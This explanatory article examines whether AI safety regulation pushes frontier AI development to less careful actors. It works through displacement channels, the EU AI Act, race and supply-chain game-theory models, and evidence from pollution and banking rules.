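# Does Safety Regulation Push Frontier AI Development to Less Careful Actors?

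## What the displacement claim says

The displacement claim is an argument against binding safety rules for artificial intelligence (AI). Its proponents argue that such rules increase total risk by pushing AI work towards countries, companies or kinds of release that the rules do not cover and where safety practice is weaker. The argument mostly concerns frontier models, the general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable of their time. Displacement here means that a rule causes an increase in AI development, release or use by actors it does not cover.

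The strongest version of the argument accepts that the dangers are real. A government can bind only the developers within its reach, and those may well be the ones that already test their models most. Suppose it makes them delay each release by several months for more testing. Customers who want the capability, investors who want returns, and researchers who want to work on the best systems can all turn to a developer that the rule does not bind. That developer tests less, secures its models less well, or publishes them so that nobody can recall them. The world then gets roughly the same capability at roughly the same time from a less careful developer, and the government can no longer see the work.

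Anthropic, the American developer of Claude, applied this reasoning to itself in the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments. If one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the company wrote, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI, dates the policy to 24 February 2026 and describes the difficulty as a collective action problem. But Anthropic was writing about a company that pauses alone. A law would also stop the company's domestic competitors, so the argument against a law has to rest on developers the law cannot reach.

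The displacement claim differs from the simpler complaint that rules make a country lose money or strategic advantage, though people often confuse the two. If a rule moved frontier development from a careful company at home to an equally careful one abroad, it would hurt the home country's economy but leave the world about as safe as before.

### Three premises

The claim needs all of the following to be true:

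1. The rule reduces some activity where it applies.
2. The activity reappears elsewhere, and does so because of the rule.
3. Those who take it up are less careful than those who gave it up.

A rule that asks companies for what they already do has little to displace. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by a Washington research institute of American state bills with European and voluntary frameworks, found that the heaviest state proposals had failed while more modest ones, close to industry practice, had become law. If that is right, the state laws now in force probably reduce very little activity. (They may also add little safety, which is a different complaint.)

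Showing that a rule caused a move requires an account of what would have happened without the rule, because activity abroad grows for many reasons. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites a survey by the British start-up network Tech Nation in which 43% of British founders said they were actively considering moving their headquarters abroad. The constraints that Tech Nation described to Parliament included shortages of specialist AI talent and of capital for growing firms, so the survey alone doesn't show that regulation was the reason.

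A less careful actor is a developer whose practices leave more risk per unit of capability than those of the developer it replaces. The comparison is between particular developers, so a foreign developer is not necessarily less careful. A company that moves its staff and methods abroad may be just as careful as it was at home.

Even if all of this holds, total risk might not rise, because that also depends on how much activity moves. Economists measure this with a leakage rate, which is the increase in an activity outside a rule's reach divided by the decrease inside it. A rate of 0.5 means that half of the decrease was offset by an increase elsewhere.

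### How activity could move

The simplest form of displacement is relocation. In the United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* (2026), Tshilidzi Marwala recalls merchants who avoided a king's tax by docking a few miles further along the coast. This is called regulatory arbitrage, which means arranging where or how one does something so that a lighter rule applies. An AI company could do the same by moving a training run, the long computation that produces a model, to a place with lighter rules. Abiri records that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, told a British consultation on copyright in April 2025 that companies choose where to train partly by "ease of compliance".

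A company can also stay where it is and withhold a product from the regulated market. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025), in *From Turing to Tomorrow*, see this as a danger for the United Kingdom, whose market is small enough that a developer might give it up rather than take on a requirement it does not already meet. Development does not move, but British users lose a model, and the effect on risk depends on what they use instead.

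Users can switch suppliers without any company doing anything. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, lets users change models with little effort. An article in Lawfare reports that Chinese open-weight models rose from less than 2% of OpenRouter's traffic in late 2024 to roughly 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. Anyone can download, run and alter an open-weight model's trained parameters, so nobody can undo its release. The rise is good evidence that users switch readily, but these models are also much cheaper than American ones, so it is poor evidence that a rule made users switch.

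A rule that slows the leading developer also lets rivals gain ground, even if they do nothing differently. Abiri notes that Chinese regulators held back ERNIE Bot, the search company Baidu's chatbot, for roughly six months while they completed a mandatory security assessment. Any competitor outside that process had those months to catch up. Strictly, this becomes displacement only when customers, money or staff move to the rival and its activity increases. But slowing the leader can also slow its followers, because they often copy some of its progress through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

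Developers can also avoid some duties by staying just under a legal threshold while doing nearly the same work. The EU AI Act puts its heaviest duties on models trained with more than a certain amount of computation, and American state bills set thresholds by computation together with cost or revenue. Building on someone else's model can also reduce a developer's duties. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a firm that modifies an existing model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original.

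Work may shift to open-weight release for similar reasons. The same European law exempts providers of many openly licensed models from keeping technical documentation for the authorities and from appointing a representative in the EU. The exemption does not cover models classed as posing systemic risk, so it gives developers no incentive to publish weights at the frontier, where the displacement claim matters most. A law without that limit would give frontier developers a reason to publish their weights.

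Last, a developer can use a model internally to write code or do research, without selling access to it. The EU AI Act's *Article 2* excludes research, testing and development that come before a model reaches the market. But the European Commission treats a model as being on the market if its developer uses it in internal processes that are essential to a product for others, and the Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) adds that the exception for purely internal use does not cover models with systemic risk. Keeping a model internal doesn't shift development to a different company, but it reduces what outsiders can see, so a supporter of the displacement claim has to argue that the same company is less careful when outsiders see less of its work.

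### What a rule attaches to

Which of these channels are open depends a good deal on what the rule applies to. The point goes back to *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), which brought the worry about displacement into the debate on frontier models, though it favoured more regulation. The paper had 24 authors, including staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. It proposed safety standards for frontier models, registration and reporting duties for their developers, and possibly licences. It left open how to avoid "regulatory flight", since such a regime could prove counterproductive if it led companies to move to places with lighter rules.

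They also proposed an answer, which is to regulate which models people in a territory can use. People are unlikely to emigrate to use a different chatbot, and companies want to sell to them where they live. Because this market-access rule applies to anyone who sells or offers a model in the territory, wherever the developer built it, moving the laboratory does not avoid it. Developers can avoid a place-of-development rule by training elsewhere, since it applies only to those who train models in the territory, wherever they sell them.

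A market-access rule may even spread beyond its own market. If a company finds it simpler to keep one standard everywhere than to build a separate product for Europe, it will follow European rules elsewhere too, which is known as the Brussels effect. This requires a market that companies do not want to lose, so Ritchie and colleagues think a Brussels effect in AI is more likely than a London one. They use "regulatory flight" to mean companies abandoning customers, whereas the 2023 paper used it to mean developers moving their activities. The remedy for such moves does not prevent companies from abandoning customers. A market-access rule also does not bind a developer that never wanted the market, and a model withheld from Europe can still help someone elsewhere attack European computers.

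Some rules apply to a company because of its nationality, wherever it trains or sells its models. CSIS reports that the American export control directive of 12 June 2026 blocked people who were not US citizens from accessing two models from Anthropic, an American company. An American developer could not escape such an order by renting servers abroad, but its foreign competitors are not bound by it and can serve the customers the developer has to turn away.

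American export controls limit which advanced chips Chinese companies can buy, so they can constrain developers whom no American safety law reaches. Abiri lists stockpiling, rented cloud computing and faster innovation at home as ways around the controls, and points to the Chinese company DeepSeek, which matched a leading OpenAI model using restricted chips. The article in Lawfare goes further and suggests that the controls may have sped up China's progress by forcing its companies to build a cheaper, open alternative. That is hard to establish, because nobody can observe how those companies would have done with all the chips they wanted.

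| What the rule attaches to | Can a developer escape by moving? | Channels that stay open |
|---|---|---|
| Sale or offer in a territory | No | Withheld products; users who turn to unregulated models |
| Training in a territory | Yes | Relocation; rivals abroad catching up |
| The company's nationality | Only by changing its legal home | Customers going to foreign suppliers |
| Supply of chips | Only by finding other computing power | Substitute chips; rented computing; more efficient training |

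### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act is the most developed market-access rule for frontier models. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been applying it in stages. The Act applies to providers that place a model on the Union market, whether they are based in the Union or elsewhere. Placing a model on the market includes offering it over the internet, as a download, through a cloud service or as part of another product.

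Since 2 August 2025, the Act has required providers of general-purpose AI models (models usable for many different tasks) to document how they built the models, inform the firms that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. Providers of the most powerful models, which the Act treats as posing "systemic risk", must also test them (including by adversarial methods), assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

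The line between the two groups depends mainly on how much computation was used to train a model. The European Commission's text of *Article 51* presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), the elementary calculations that a computer performs. A provider above this threshold may argue that its model poses no systemic risk, and the Commission may designate a model below it as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact match those of the strongest models. The Commission can also change the threshold. A developer that stays just under 10^25 operations to avoid the duties could therefore still become subject to them.

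These duties carried no penalties for the first year. The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, although models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. *Article 101* (European Commission) allows fines of up to 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also demand information, obtain access to a model, require a provider to reduce risks, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. Refusing a request for information is enough for a fine (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Commission says that it prefers to start with technical talks, and that most of the relevant providers have signed the code of practice, which is one way to show compliance. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed the separate duties for "high-risk" uses of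 AI, such as border control, to December 2027 and August 2028.

### Who presses the claim and who disputes it

In American politics, the argument is usually about China. Sheehan (2026), in *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China*, calls competition with China the constant refrain of those who oppose AI regulation. In May 2026, President Trump called off the signing of an order on government testing of new models, hours before the ceremony, because he did not want to "get in the way of that lead". His remark is about advantage. It becomes the displacement claim only if one adds that Chinese developers would take over development that American developers gave up, and that the Chinese developers are less careful.

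Some who share this worry argue for international coordination rather than less regulation. Marwala warns that avoiding safety rules could become a competitive advantage, and wants governments to recognise one another's safety standards. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026), which borrows from bank supervision, predicts that uneven adoption will create "regulatory havens" and that strict rules could drive work underground. It proposes a common baseline among the United States, the EU and a third major jurisdiction.

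Critics mostly dispute that rules slow anyone down very much. Sheehan observes that China, under the heaviest AI regulation in the world, largely caught up with the United States over four years. This shows that rapid progress is possible under regulation, but not how fast China would have moved without the rules, and Sheehan does not claim that the rules caused this progress. In Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Scott Alexander estimates that the concrete demands of safety advocates would shift the race by perhaps 1 to 2%, compared with a tenfold American advantage in computing power. This is a rough personal estimate, and it leaves out harsher measures such as a pause by one country alone.

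Abiri argues that leads in AI do not last, noting that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. His argument is awkward for both camps. If followers catch up within months whatever the leader does, a safety rule is not the cause, and the causal premise fails. But the rule also does not keep the capability from less careful actors. It can make the leader's own models safer, and perhaps delay others in copying them.

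## Models of when displacement makes the world less safe

A rule can displace work and still leave the world safer, because it also lowers the risk of the work that stays. The net effect depends partly on how that reduction compares with any added risk from the work that moves.

### The break-even condition

Suppose that the developers in one country do an amount A of frontier AI work, and that each unit of it carries a risk r0. Total risk is then A × r0. A safety rule reduces the work by an amount D and lowers the risk of each remaining unit to r1. A share L of the lost work, the leakage rate, reappears among developers outside the rule, where each unit carries a risk rw. Total risk becomes

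(A − D) × r1 + L × D × rw

and the rule has backfired if this is more than A × r0.

Suppose two hypothetical rules each apply to 100 units of work, each unit with a risk of 1, and outside developers are three times as risky (rw = 3). The first rule is cheap to comply with. It drives away 10 units, half of which reappear outside, and lowers the risk of the other 90 to 0.8. The work that stays contributes 72, the 5 displaced units contribute 15, and total risk falls from 100 to 87. The second rule is expensive to comply with. It drives away 30 units, four fifths of which reappear outside, and lowers the risk of the other 70 only to 0.95. The work that stays contributes 66.5, the 24 displaced units contribute 72, and total risk rises from 100 to 138.5.

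The amount of work driven away explains more of the difference than any other factor. If the costly rule drove away 10 units instead of 30, total risk would fall from 138.5 to 109.5. Cutting its leakage rate to 0.5 would lower the total nearly as much, to 111.5, while making the remaining work as safe as under the cheap rule would lower it only to 128. The outsiders are equally careless in both cases, so their carelessness explains none of the difference. Because the amount driven away (D) and the leakage rate (L) multiply each other, a rule with high values of both does much more harm than a rule with a high value of only one.

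Rearranging the condition gives the leakage rate at which a rule breaks even:

L* = [r1 + (A/D) × (r0 − r1)] / rw

The break-even rate is about 0.93 for the cheap rule, so nearly all the lost work would have to reappear outside before the rule did harm. For the costly rule it is about 0.37. As D shrinks towards zero, the break-even rate grows without limit. A rule that makes work safer while driving almost none of it away therefore reduces risk however careless the outsiders are, which is why so much of the dispute is about how much safety rules slow developers down. At the other extreme, a country that bans frontier work altogether has no remaining work to make safer, so its break-even rate is r0/rw, or one third in these examples. If the outsiders are exactly as careful as the home developers were before the rule, the break-even rate is at least 1, and the rule cannot raise total risk unless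 more work appears outside than disappears at home.

The formula holds rw fixed, though a Brussels effect would lower it. L could be negative if slowing the leader also slowed the followers who copy it. The formula also includes only risk, so it leaves out any benefits the lost work would have produced.

### When the first developer decides the outcome

Adding up risks unit by unit is reasonable for harms such as fraud, where two careless developers do roughly twice the damage of one. It fails if the first developer to reach some threshold of capability determines the outcome for everyone. The risk then depends on who gets there first and how careful that developer is, and hardly at all on how much work happens outside the rule.

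Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a regulated developer has an 80% chance of winning the race and would then cause a disaster with probability 10%, while its only rival would cause one with probability 30%. The overall chance of disaster is 14%. A rule that lowers the developer's own risk to 8% reduces the overall chance to 12.4% if each side's chance of winning stays the same. But if the rule also lowers the developer's chance of winning to 70%, the overall chance of disaster rises to 14.6%. The rule makes disaster more likely overall if the developer's chance of winning falls below about 73%. A small loss of position can therefore cancel a gain in safety, even if no laboratory moves abroad. But if the leader is two years ahead and the rule delays it by three months, its chance of winning barely changes and nearly all of the safety gain remains.

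Nobody knows whether AI has such a threshold. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) argue in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that competition pushes companies to cut safety only if being first brings a real advantage, and they note that late entrants often do better than pioneers. They also say AI may be a perpetual race, in which companies keep trying to stay ahead with no finish line. The additive formula would fit such a race better, though a company only just ahead would still have a reason to hurry.

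*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race that ends when one team builds the first powerful AI. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, c − s, builds the AI, which works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity, so at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When µ is high, capability matters much more to the score than cutting corners on safety.

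If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning is worth s × e more to the team than a rival's win. But the cut also makes disaster ε more likely if the team wins, which happens with probability 1/n. The two effects balance at s = µ/(e × n), or at full safety if that value exceeds 1. More rivals therefore mean less safety, because a team with a small chance of winning has little to lose by making its victory dangerous.

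If every team knows every capability, the leader needs only to stop the runner-up from trying to overtake it. It chooses a safety level of Δ/e, where Δ is its lead, so a close race is a dangerous one. There is also a case in between, in which each team knows its own capability but not the others'. With µ = 2 and e = 1, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster:

| Number of teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everything |
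|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Information makes things worse here because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, knows it has to take risks to win. Extra rivals usually make things worse too, except when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, a larger field is more likely to include a team good enough to win safely.

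Armstrong and colleagues did not include a regulator in their model, but adding one is easy. Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with e = 1 and a leader that is 0.2 ahead. Without a rule, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. Now suppose a law binds only the leader. If it requires a safety level of 0.3, the follower can win by choosing a level just under 0.1, and it prefers that to losing. The chance of disaster rises to about 90%. If the law requires 0.9, the follower still wins, but it can do so with a safety level just under 0.7, and the chance of disaster falls to about 30%.

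The follower overtakes the leader under both laws, but the strict law makes the world much safer because a follower chasing a slow leader can be careful and still win. In this two-team race, a law on the leader helps if it requires more than Δ × (1 + 1/e), which is 0.4 here. It does harm if it requires less than that but still enough to make the leader lose the race.

A third team can change this result. Suppose another unregulated team is just 0.05 behind the follower. If a law requires complete safety from the leader, the two unregulated teams race each other, the winner's safety level drops to 0.05, and the chance of disaster rises from 80% to 95%. The effect of a law therefore depends on whether the developers outside it are close rivals, and also on whom it binds. If it binds only the follower in a two-team race and requires a safety level of 0.5, the leader can raise its safety level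 to almost 0.7 without losing. On these assumptions, a place-of-development rule can backfire only in a country whose developers are ahead.

A more recent model treats the danger differently. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026), two firms advance their technology at the same speed until they choose to stop, and a disaster that ends both firms' profits becomes more likely as the more advanced firm goes further. How far the other firm has got makes no difference to the risk. The additive formula would then overstate the harm from displacement, because work that moves to a developer behind the frontier adds no danger at all. (A model that helps someone carry out a cyberattack can do so from well behind the frontier, so this applies to loss of control of the most advanced systems much better than to misuse.)

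Each firm in this model compares the extra profit from a further step with the extra risk. When the risk is high enough, it wants to stop if and only if its rival stops. Fudenberg and Koh prove that if each firm can see at once that the other has stopped, the race ends no later than a definite point, which depends on how profits and risk grow. So a law that visibly stopped one firm before that point would not lead the other to go beyond it. But if news of a stop travels slowly, or if each firm strongly suspects that the other will never stop, both may race on until disaster is certain. In *Racing to the Precipice*, better information increased the danger because a firm learned that its rival was close. Here it mostly helps, because a firm learns that its rival has stopped. More transparency can still do harm at moderate levels of trust, by tempting each firm to wait for the other to stop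 first.

Both firms carry the same risk at the same level of technology, so the model leaves out the less careful actor on whom the displacement claim depends. It also assumes that a large enough shared danger will stop a firm. By contrast, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes that when the winner gains a large advantage, the players race however large the shared catastrophe would be. Whether an unregulated rival would ever stop voluntarily therefore depends heavily on what a modeller assumes about the winner's advantage.

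### Over-regulation and conditional safety

Another family of models considers whether a rule can do more harm than good even if nobody escapes it. These models use evolutionary game theory, in which players copy strategies that have worked well for others. *To regulate or not* (2019) introduced the basic race model, and *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) used it to study sanctions.

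In one model, two developers race through a number of steps towards a large prize. A safe developer pays a cost at each step and moves at speed 1. An unsafe developer pays nothing and moves at a higher speed s, but with probability p it suffers a disaster and loses everything it has gained. Suppose s = 1.5. Two unsafe developers then reach the prize 1.5 times as fast as two safe ones and keep it with probability 1 − p, so they are better off if 1.5 × (1 − p) is more than 1, which means p is below one third.

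When the risk is below one third, unsafe work spreads and is also best for the population as a whole. Between one third and about 78%, everyone would be better off if all developers worked safely, but unsafe work spreads anyway. Above 78%, safe work spreads without regulation, so only the middle range needs a regulator. A sanction that slows every unsafe developer helps in that range, but in the low-risk range it suppresses beneficial risk-taking. Early in the life of a technology, a regulator may not know which range it is in.

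Han and colleagues propose letting developers choose whether to promise safe conduct, and punishing only those who promise and then cheat. In their calculations, this does not discourage useful risk-taking, and it produces more safe work in the middle range than punishment alone. It works partly because many of the players who promise do so conditionally, and work unsafely if the other side refuses to promise. The same group compared penalties with rewards in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2021). A later review, *Employing AI to Better Understand Our Morals*, reports that rewarding safe developers can speed them up in several scenarios while keeping their work safe.

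These results apply less to catastrophic risk than the word "over-regulation" suggests. *To regulate or not* makes clear that the risk in its basic model is personal, so an unsafe developer can lose its own winnings but harms nobody else. If a disaster also hurt the public, unsafe work would stop being worthwhile at a much lower risk of one. The sanctions also reach every unsafe developer in the race, so the model can show that a rule has drawbacks at home but not that it moves risk elsewhere.

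There is a little evidence of how people play such games. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), paired participants chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and had a higher immediate payoff. Each unsafe choice also raised the player's own chance of a setback after winning or tying the race, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. A race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. The main analysis covered 2,888 choices by 338 people.

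The researchers had predicted that people facing a 90% maximum would play more safely than people facing 60%, but found no significant difference. People's general attitude to risk did not predict their choices either. People were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had just done so, and this held in every version of the analysis. They also tended to choose it more when they were behind, but that finding is weaker because part of it was statistically significant only when the analysis accounted for each player's first choice. Both patterns came from exploratory analysis after the original predictions had failed, so they need a fresh test.

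The experiment doesn't test displacement, because both players in a pair always faced the same rules. Researchers could test it by forcing one player to choose safe development and observing what the other did. In the exploratory results, people tended to play more safely when their opponent played safely and when they were ahead. If these patterns are real, they suggest that the unregulated player, who would be in both situations, would tend to play more safely, like the careful follower in the two-team race above. They also suggest that a developer that has fallen behind because of a rule would be under more pressure to cut whatever corners the rule still allows.

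### Backfire within one supply chain

A rule can also lower safety without any rival gaining from it. For many AI products, one developer builds a general-purpose model and a specialist adapts it, for example for hospitals or law firms. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) analyses how a minimum safety standard affects both.

In the simplest version of their game, safety is the only thing that the two partners invest in. The general-purpose developer moves first and brings the model to a safety level b0, at a cost of b0². The specialist then raises it to a level b1, at a cost of (b1 − b0)². The product earns revenue equal to b1. Suppose that the partners split this evenly. The game then runs as follows:

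1. Without a rule, each partner adds safety until a little more would cost as much as its half of the extra revenue. Each adds 0.25, the product reaches 0.5, and each partner earns 0.1875.
2. The government now requires the specialist, and only the specialist, to deliver a safety level of at least 0.49. This is slightly less than the partners were already achieving.
3. The general-purpose developer sees that the specialist must reach 0.49 wherever it starts from. If the developer adds no safety at all, the specialist has to pay about 0.240 to comply and earns 0.245, so it just about stays in business.
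4. The developer therefore adds nothing and earns 0.245 instead of 0.1875. The specialist does all the work and stops at the legal minimum. The product ends up at 0.49 instead of 0.5.

The loss is tiny in this example but can be larger. With an even split, a minimum of 0.4 lowers the product to 0.4. If the minimum is below 0.375, the developer earns more by investing as before, so the rule has no effect. A minimum of 0.5 or higher cannot backfire, because the product has to meet it. The partners may also renegotiate their shares once they know the rule. In Laufer and colleagues' worked example, the developer then gets about 88% of the revenue, and the product still reaches only 0.49.

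Minimum standards for both partners can do much better. Suppose the law requires 0.5 from the general-purpose developer and 1 from the finished product. Each partner adds 0.5, safety doubles, and each earns 0.25, which is more than either earned without a rule. They could not have reached this outcome with a simple promise, because once the developer had put in 0.5, the specialist would have earned more by adding only 0.25, and the developer would have known this beforehand. The law lets each rely on the other, which may be one reason companies sometimes ask for regulation.

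The version published in PNAS, by Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2026), extends these results to games in which the partners also invest in the product's performance. Weak standards backfire in a broad class of these games. This can happen when the law applies only to the specialist or to both partners, but never when it applies only to the general-purpose developer. Laufer and colleagues stress that they have shown what can happen in a stylised game and have not measured the effect of any actual law.

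No work moves to anyone outside the rule here, so this result is not evidence of flight abroad. In the break-even formula, the leakage rate is zero and the harm comes from r1 rising above r0. The displacement claim is an argument for lighter rules, while a government worried about this kind of backfire should make its rule stricter or apply it further up the chain. Both problems could still occur together if the general-purpose developer sold the same weakened model in countries that require nothing of specialists, because nobody there would have to compensate for the weakness.

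### Arbitrage, deregulation and domestic harm

Most of the debate is verbal rather than mathematical, but each argument can be related to a part of the break-even condition. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold describe regulation as a sequence of moves. A government decides whether to regulate, and companies then comply or evade. If they evade, the government can tolerate it or step up enforcement, for example by applying its law to conduct abroad that has effects at home. Companies can respond by leaving the market, as Google and Meta did in China rather than accept its censorship laws.

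Governments therefore face a trade-off. If they tolerate differences between countries' rules, companies can exploit them. If each government enforces its own rules everywhere it can reach, companies have to build separate products for separate markets and lose economies of scale. *AI regulation* (Lancieri, 2025) predicts that this tension will produce some harmonisation among clubs of like-minded countries, despite strong pressure towards isolation. Lancieri and colleagues think a worldwide regime is unlikely in the near future, and that a Brussels effect is also unlikely.

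This account is useful for explaining what determines L. Leakage will be high where evasion is cheap and enforcement weak, and lower where governments can act against evasion and companies cannot afford to leave. But the account helps little with rw. Its main example of a country inviting companies to relocate is the United States after President Trump's executive order of January 2025 withdrew several federal safety measures, and a European developer could move there without becoming less careful.

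Abiri argues against a belief closely related to the claim, that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. He calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice". *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes a similar view, that a government should avoid any rule that slows its own developers and should try to slow everyone else's. According to Abiri, the sacrifice makes sense only if a temporary gain in speed produces a lasting lead, safety rules cause enough delay to matter, and being first adds more security than hasty deployment removes, and he denies all three.

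The point about lost time weakens the displacement claim most, because it implies that D is close to zero. But Abiri's evidence for it is fairly general, including companies' reports that good governance makes development smoother and the history of environmental rules for cars. Neither shows how much a particular licensing or testing requirement would slow a frontier developer.

Abiri's case against lasting leads is better documented: falling costs, open publication and researchers who change employers all help followers catch up. But it counts against the claim only if no threshold decides the outcome of the race. If one does, a lead of a few months at the right moment is enough, and Abiri allows that the sacrifice might be rational if a year of superiority brought decisive strategic benefits.

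"Mutually assured deregulation" is what happens when every government reasons this way. Each drops its safeguards for fear of the others, and all end up more exposed. A supporter of the displacement claim could accept this and still refuse to regulate alone, because in a prisoner's dilemma a player who holds back alone does worse, even though everyone would be better off if all held back. To show that one country should regulate by itself, Abiri also needs the point that deregulation harms the country that does it, through cyberattacks, disinformation or biological weapons. That depends on how much of the harm from a country's AI falls on the country itself.

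The legal scholar Cass Sunstein centres his argument in *AI Regulation and the China Question* (Sunstein, 2026) on domestic harms that a country can reduce on its own. Nobody, he writes, would postpone the Clean Air Act, the main American law on air pollution, until China passed one too, since the law reduces smoke that harms Americans. Similarly, American courts can hold AI companies liable for libel or fraud whatever China does. Sunstein favours a regulatory commission that would build on such laws, as long as it deals with serious domestic risks, does not stifle desirable innovation and does not endanger American interests. A rule could fail the last two conditions. In one of his examples, a rule meant to prevent AI cyberattacks could also hold back the AI that defends against them.

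The break-even formula can express his point with one more number. Let k be the share of the harm done by outside developers that reaches the regulating country. Risk at home after the rule is then (A − D) × r1 + k × L × D × rw. For a libel published and read abroad, k is close to zero, and any rule that makes domestic AI safer helps the country that adopts it. Even the costly rule from the earlier example, which raised the world's total risk to 138.5, would reduce risk at home if k were below about 0.47. (The rest of the world would be worse off, and Sunstein thinks that harm to foreigners should count.)

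Catastrophic risk does not fit this picture well. An engineered pandemic or an AI system beyond human control would not stay in the country where it began, so k is close to 1. In a comment below the essay, Matt Reardon adds that many people expect AI to become a winner-take-all contest beyond some level of capability, with a small chance that the same conduct ruins everyone. He grants that some AI rules are worthwhile regardless of competition, but he thinks the current debate is about the much stronger rules that would make people feel secure against existential risk, and that those rules directly affect the race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) says that regulation can sometimes control a race to the bottom within a state, but that such control is much harder to enforce beyond its borders.

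Sunstein's other analogy, climate change, is closer to the hard case, since a tonne of carbon dioxide causes the same warming wherever it is emitted. He argues that a country should still cut its emissions even if it acts alone, partly because doing so also reduces local air pollution. A national limit reduces warming as long as it raises emissions abroad by less than it cuts them at home. But displaced AI work may be more dangerous than the work it replaces. Carbon leakage rates can therefore suggest how readily activity moves, but not how much leakage would make an AI safety rule counterproductive.

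## Statistical studies of pollution and banking rules

Governments have often tightened pollution or banking rules while other countries left theirs alone, so economists have been able to measure how much activity moved. As with AI, the hard part is showing that the rule caused the move. The better studies therefore use a difference-in-differences design, which compares firms or places that a rule affected with similar ones that it did not, before and after the rule changed. If both groups would otherwise have changed in the same way, any gap that opens between them is the effect of the rule.

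### The pollution haven hypothesis

The pollution haven hypothesis is the idea that dirty industries move to countries with weak environmental rules. Tanaka, Teshima and Verhoogen (2022) explain in *North-South Displacement Effects of Environmental Regulation* that economists use the term both when polluting work leaves a country that has tightened its rules and when easier trade moves pollution to countries with weaker rules, even though no rules have changed. The second effect occurred when the North American Free Trade Agreement opened up trade in used cars. Old cars went from the United States to Mexico and stayed on the road longer, which increased pollution overall. Because no environmental rule had changed, the case provides little evidence about whether stricter rules backfire.

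Early studies mostly compared places at a single point in time and found little sign that rules drove industry away. But places with strict rules often also have skilled workers and large markets, which can keep factories there despite the rules. Studies of changes in the law have found more movement. Several showed that polluting industry shifted between parts of the United States in response to the Clean Air Act. There is much less evidence of industry moving from rich countries to poor ones.

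*US Environmental Regulation and FDI* (Hanna, 2010) is the leading study of firms moving abroad in response to regulation. It follows American multinationals from 1966 to 1999. The Clean Air Act amendments put stricter rules on areas whose air was too dirty, so firms in the same industry could face very different rules depending on their plants' locations. This allowed Hanna to control for each firm's characteristics and for industry trends. The amendments caused regulated multinationals to increase their foreign assets by 5.3%.

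Hanna's results are good evidence that rules can push investment abroad, but the 5.3% figure measures only growth in what the firms owned abroad, so it is not a leakage rate. Tanaka and colleagues note that the extra investment did not go disproportionately to developing countries. The results therefore give much stronger support to the premise that rules move activity than to the premise that it moves to less careful places.

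Tanaka and colleagues also review a study of Chinese cities. Cities that tightened their environmental rules more than others lost investment from countries with weaker protections than China's, but not from countries with stronger ones. Investors used to strict rules apparently had less reason to leave. If the same happened in AI, a safety rule would mostly drive away the least careful developers. The break-even formula would then understate the rule's benefit at home, because it assumes that the work that leaves is as risky as the work that stays.

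### Battery recycling in Mexico

Lead-acid battery recycling is the closest measured case of harm moving with the work. Recycling plants melt down these batteries, the kind that start most cars, to recover the lead, and some of it escapes into the air. Lead damages children's learning and can slow fetal growth. In January 2009, the US Environmental Protection Agency cut its limit for lead in outdoor air from 1.5 to 0.15 micrograms per cubic metre, while Mexico kept its limit at 1.5.

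The United States has not ratified the Basel Convention, the treaty on trade in hazardous waste, and had agreements to export such waste only to Canada and Mexico. Mexico was therefore the only poorer country with weaker rules to which a recycler could send it. This allowed Tanaka and colleagues to trace the effects of the new standard both in American air and in Mexican hospitals.

Tanaka and colleagues began with 142 air monitors within two miles of American plants that emitted lead. The concentration of lead fell by 0.242 micrograms more where the air had been above the new limit than where it had already been below it, a difference equal to 44% of the average of 0.549. The standard error is 0.047, so the true figure probably lies between about 0.15 and 0.34. Some plants cleaned up, but the industry also shrank. American production of lead from old batteries fell by 13% between 2007 and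 2014, and only 10 of the 15 recycling plants running in 2007 were still open at the end of 2014.

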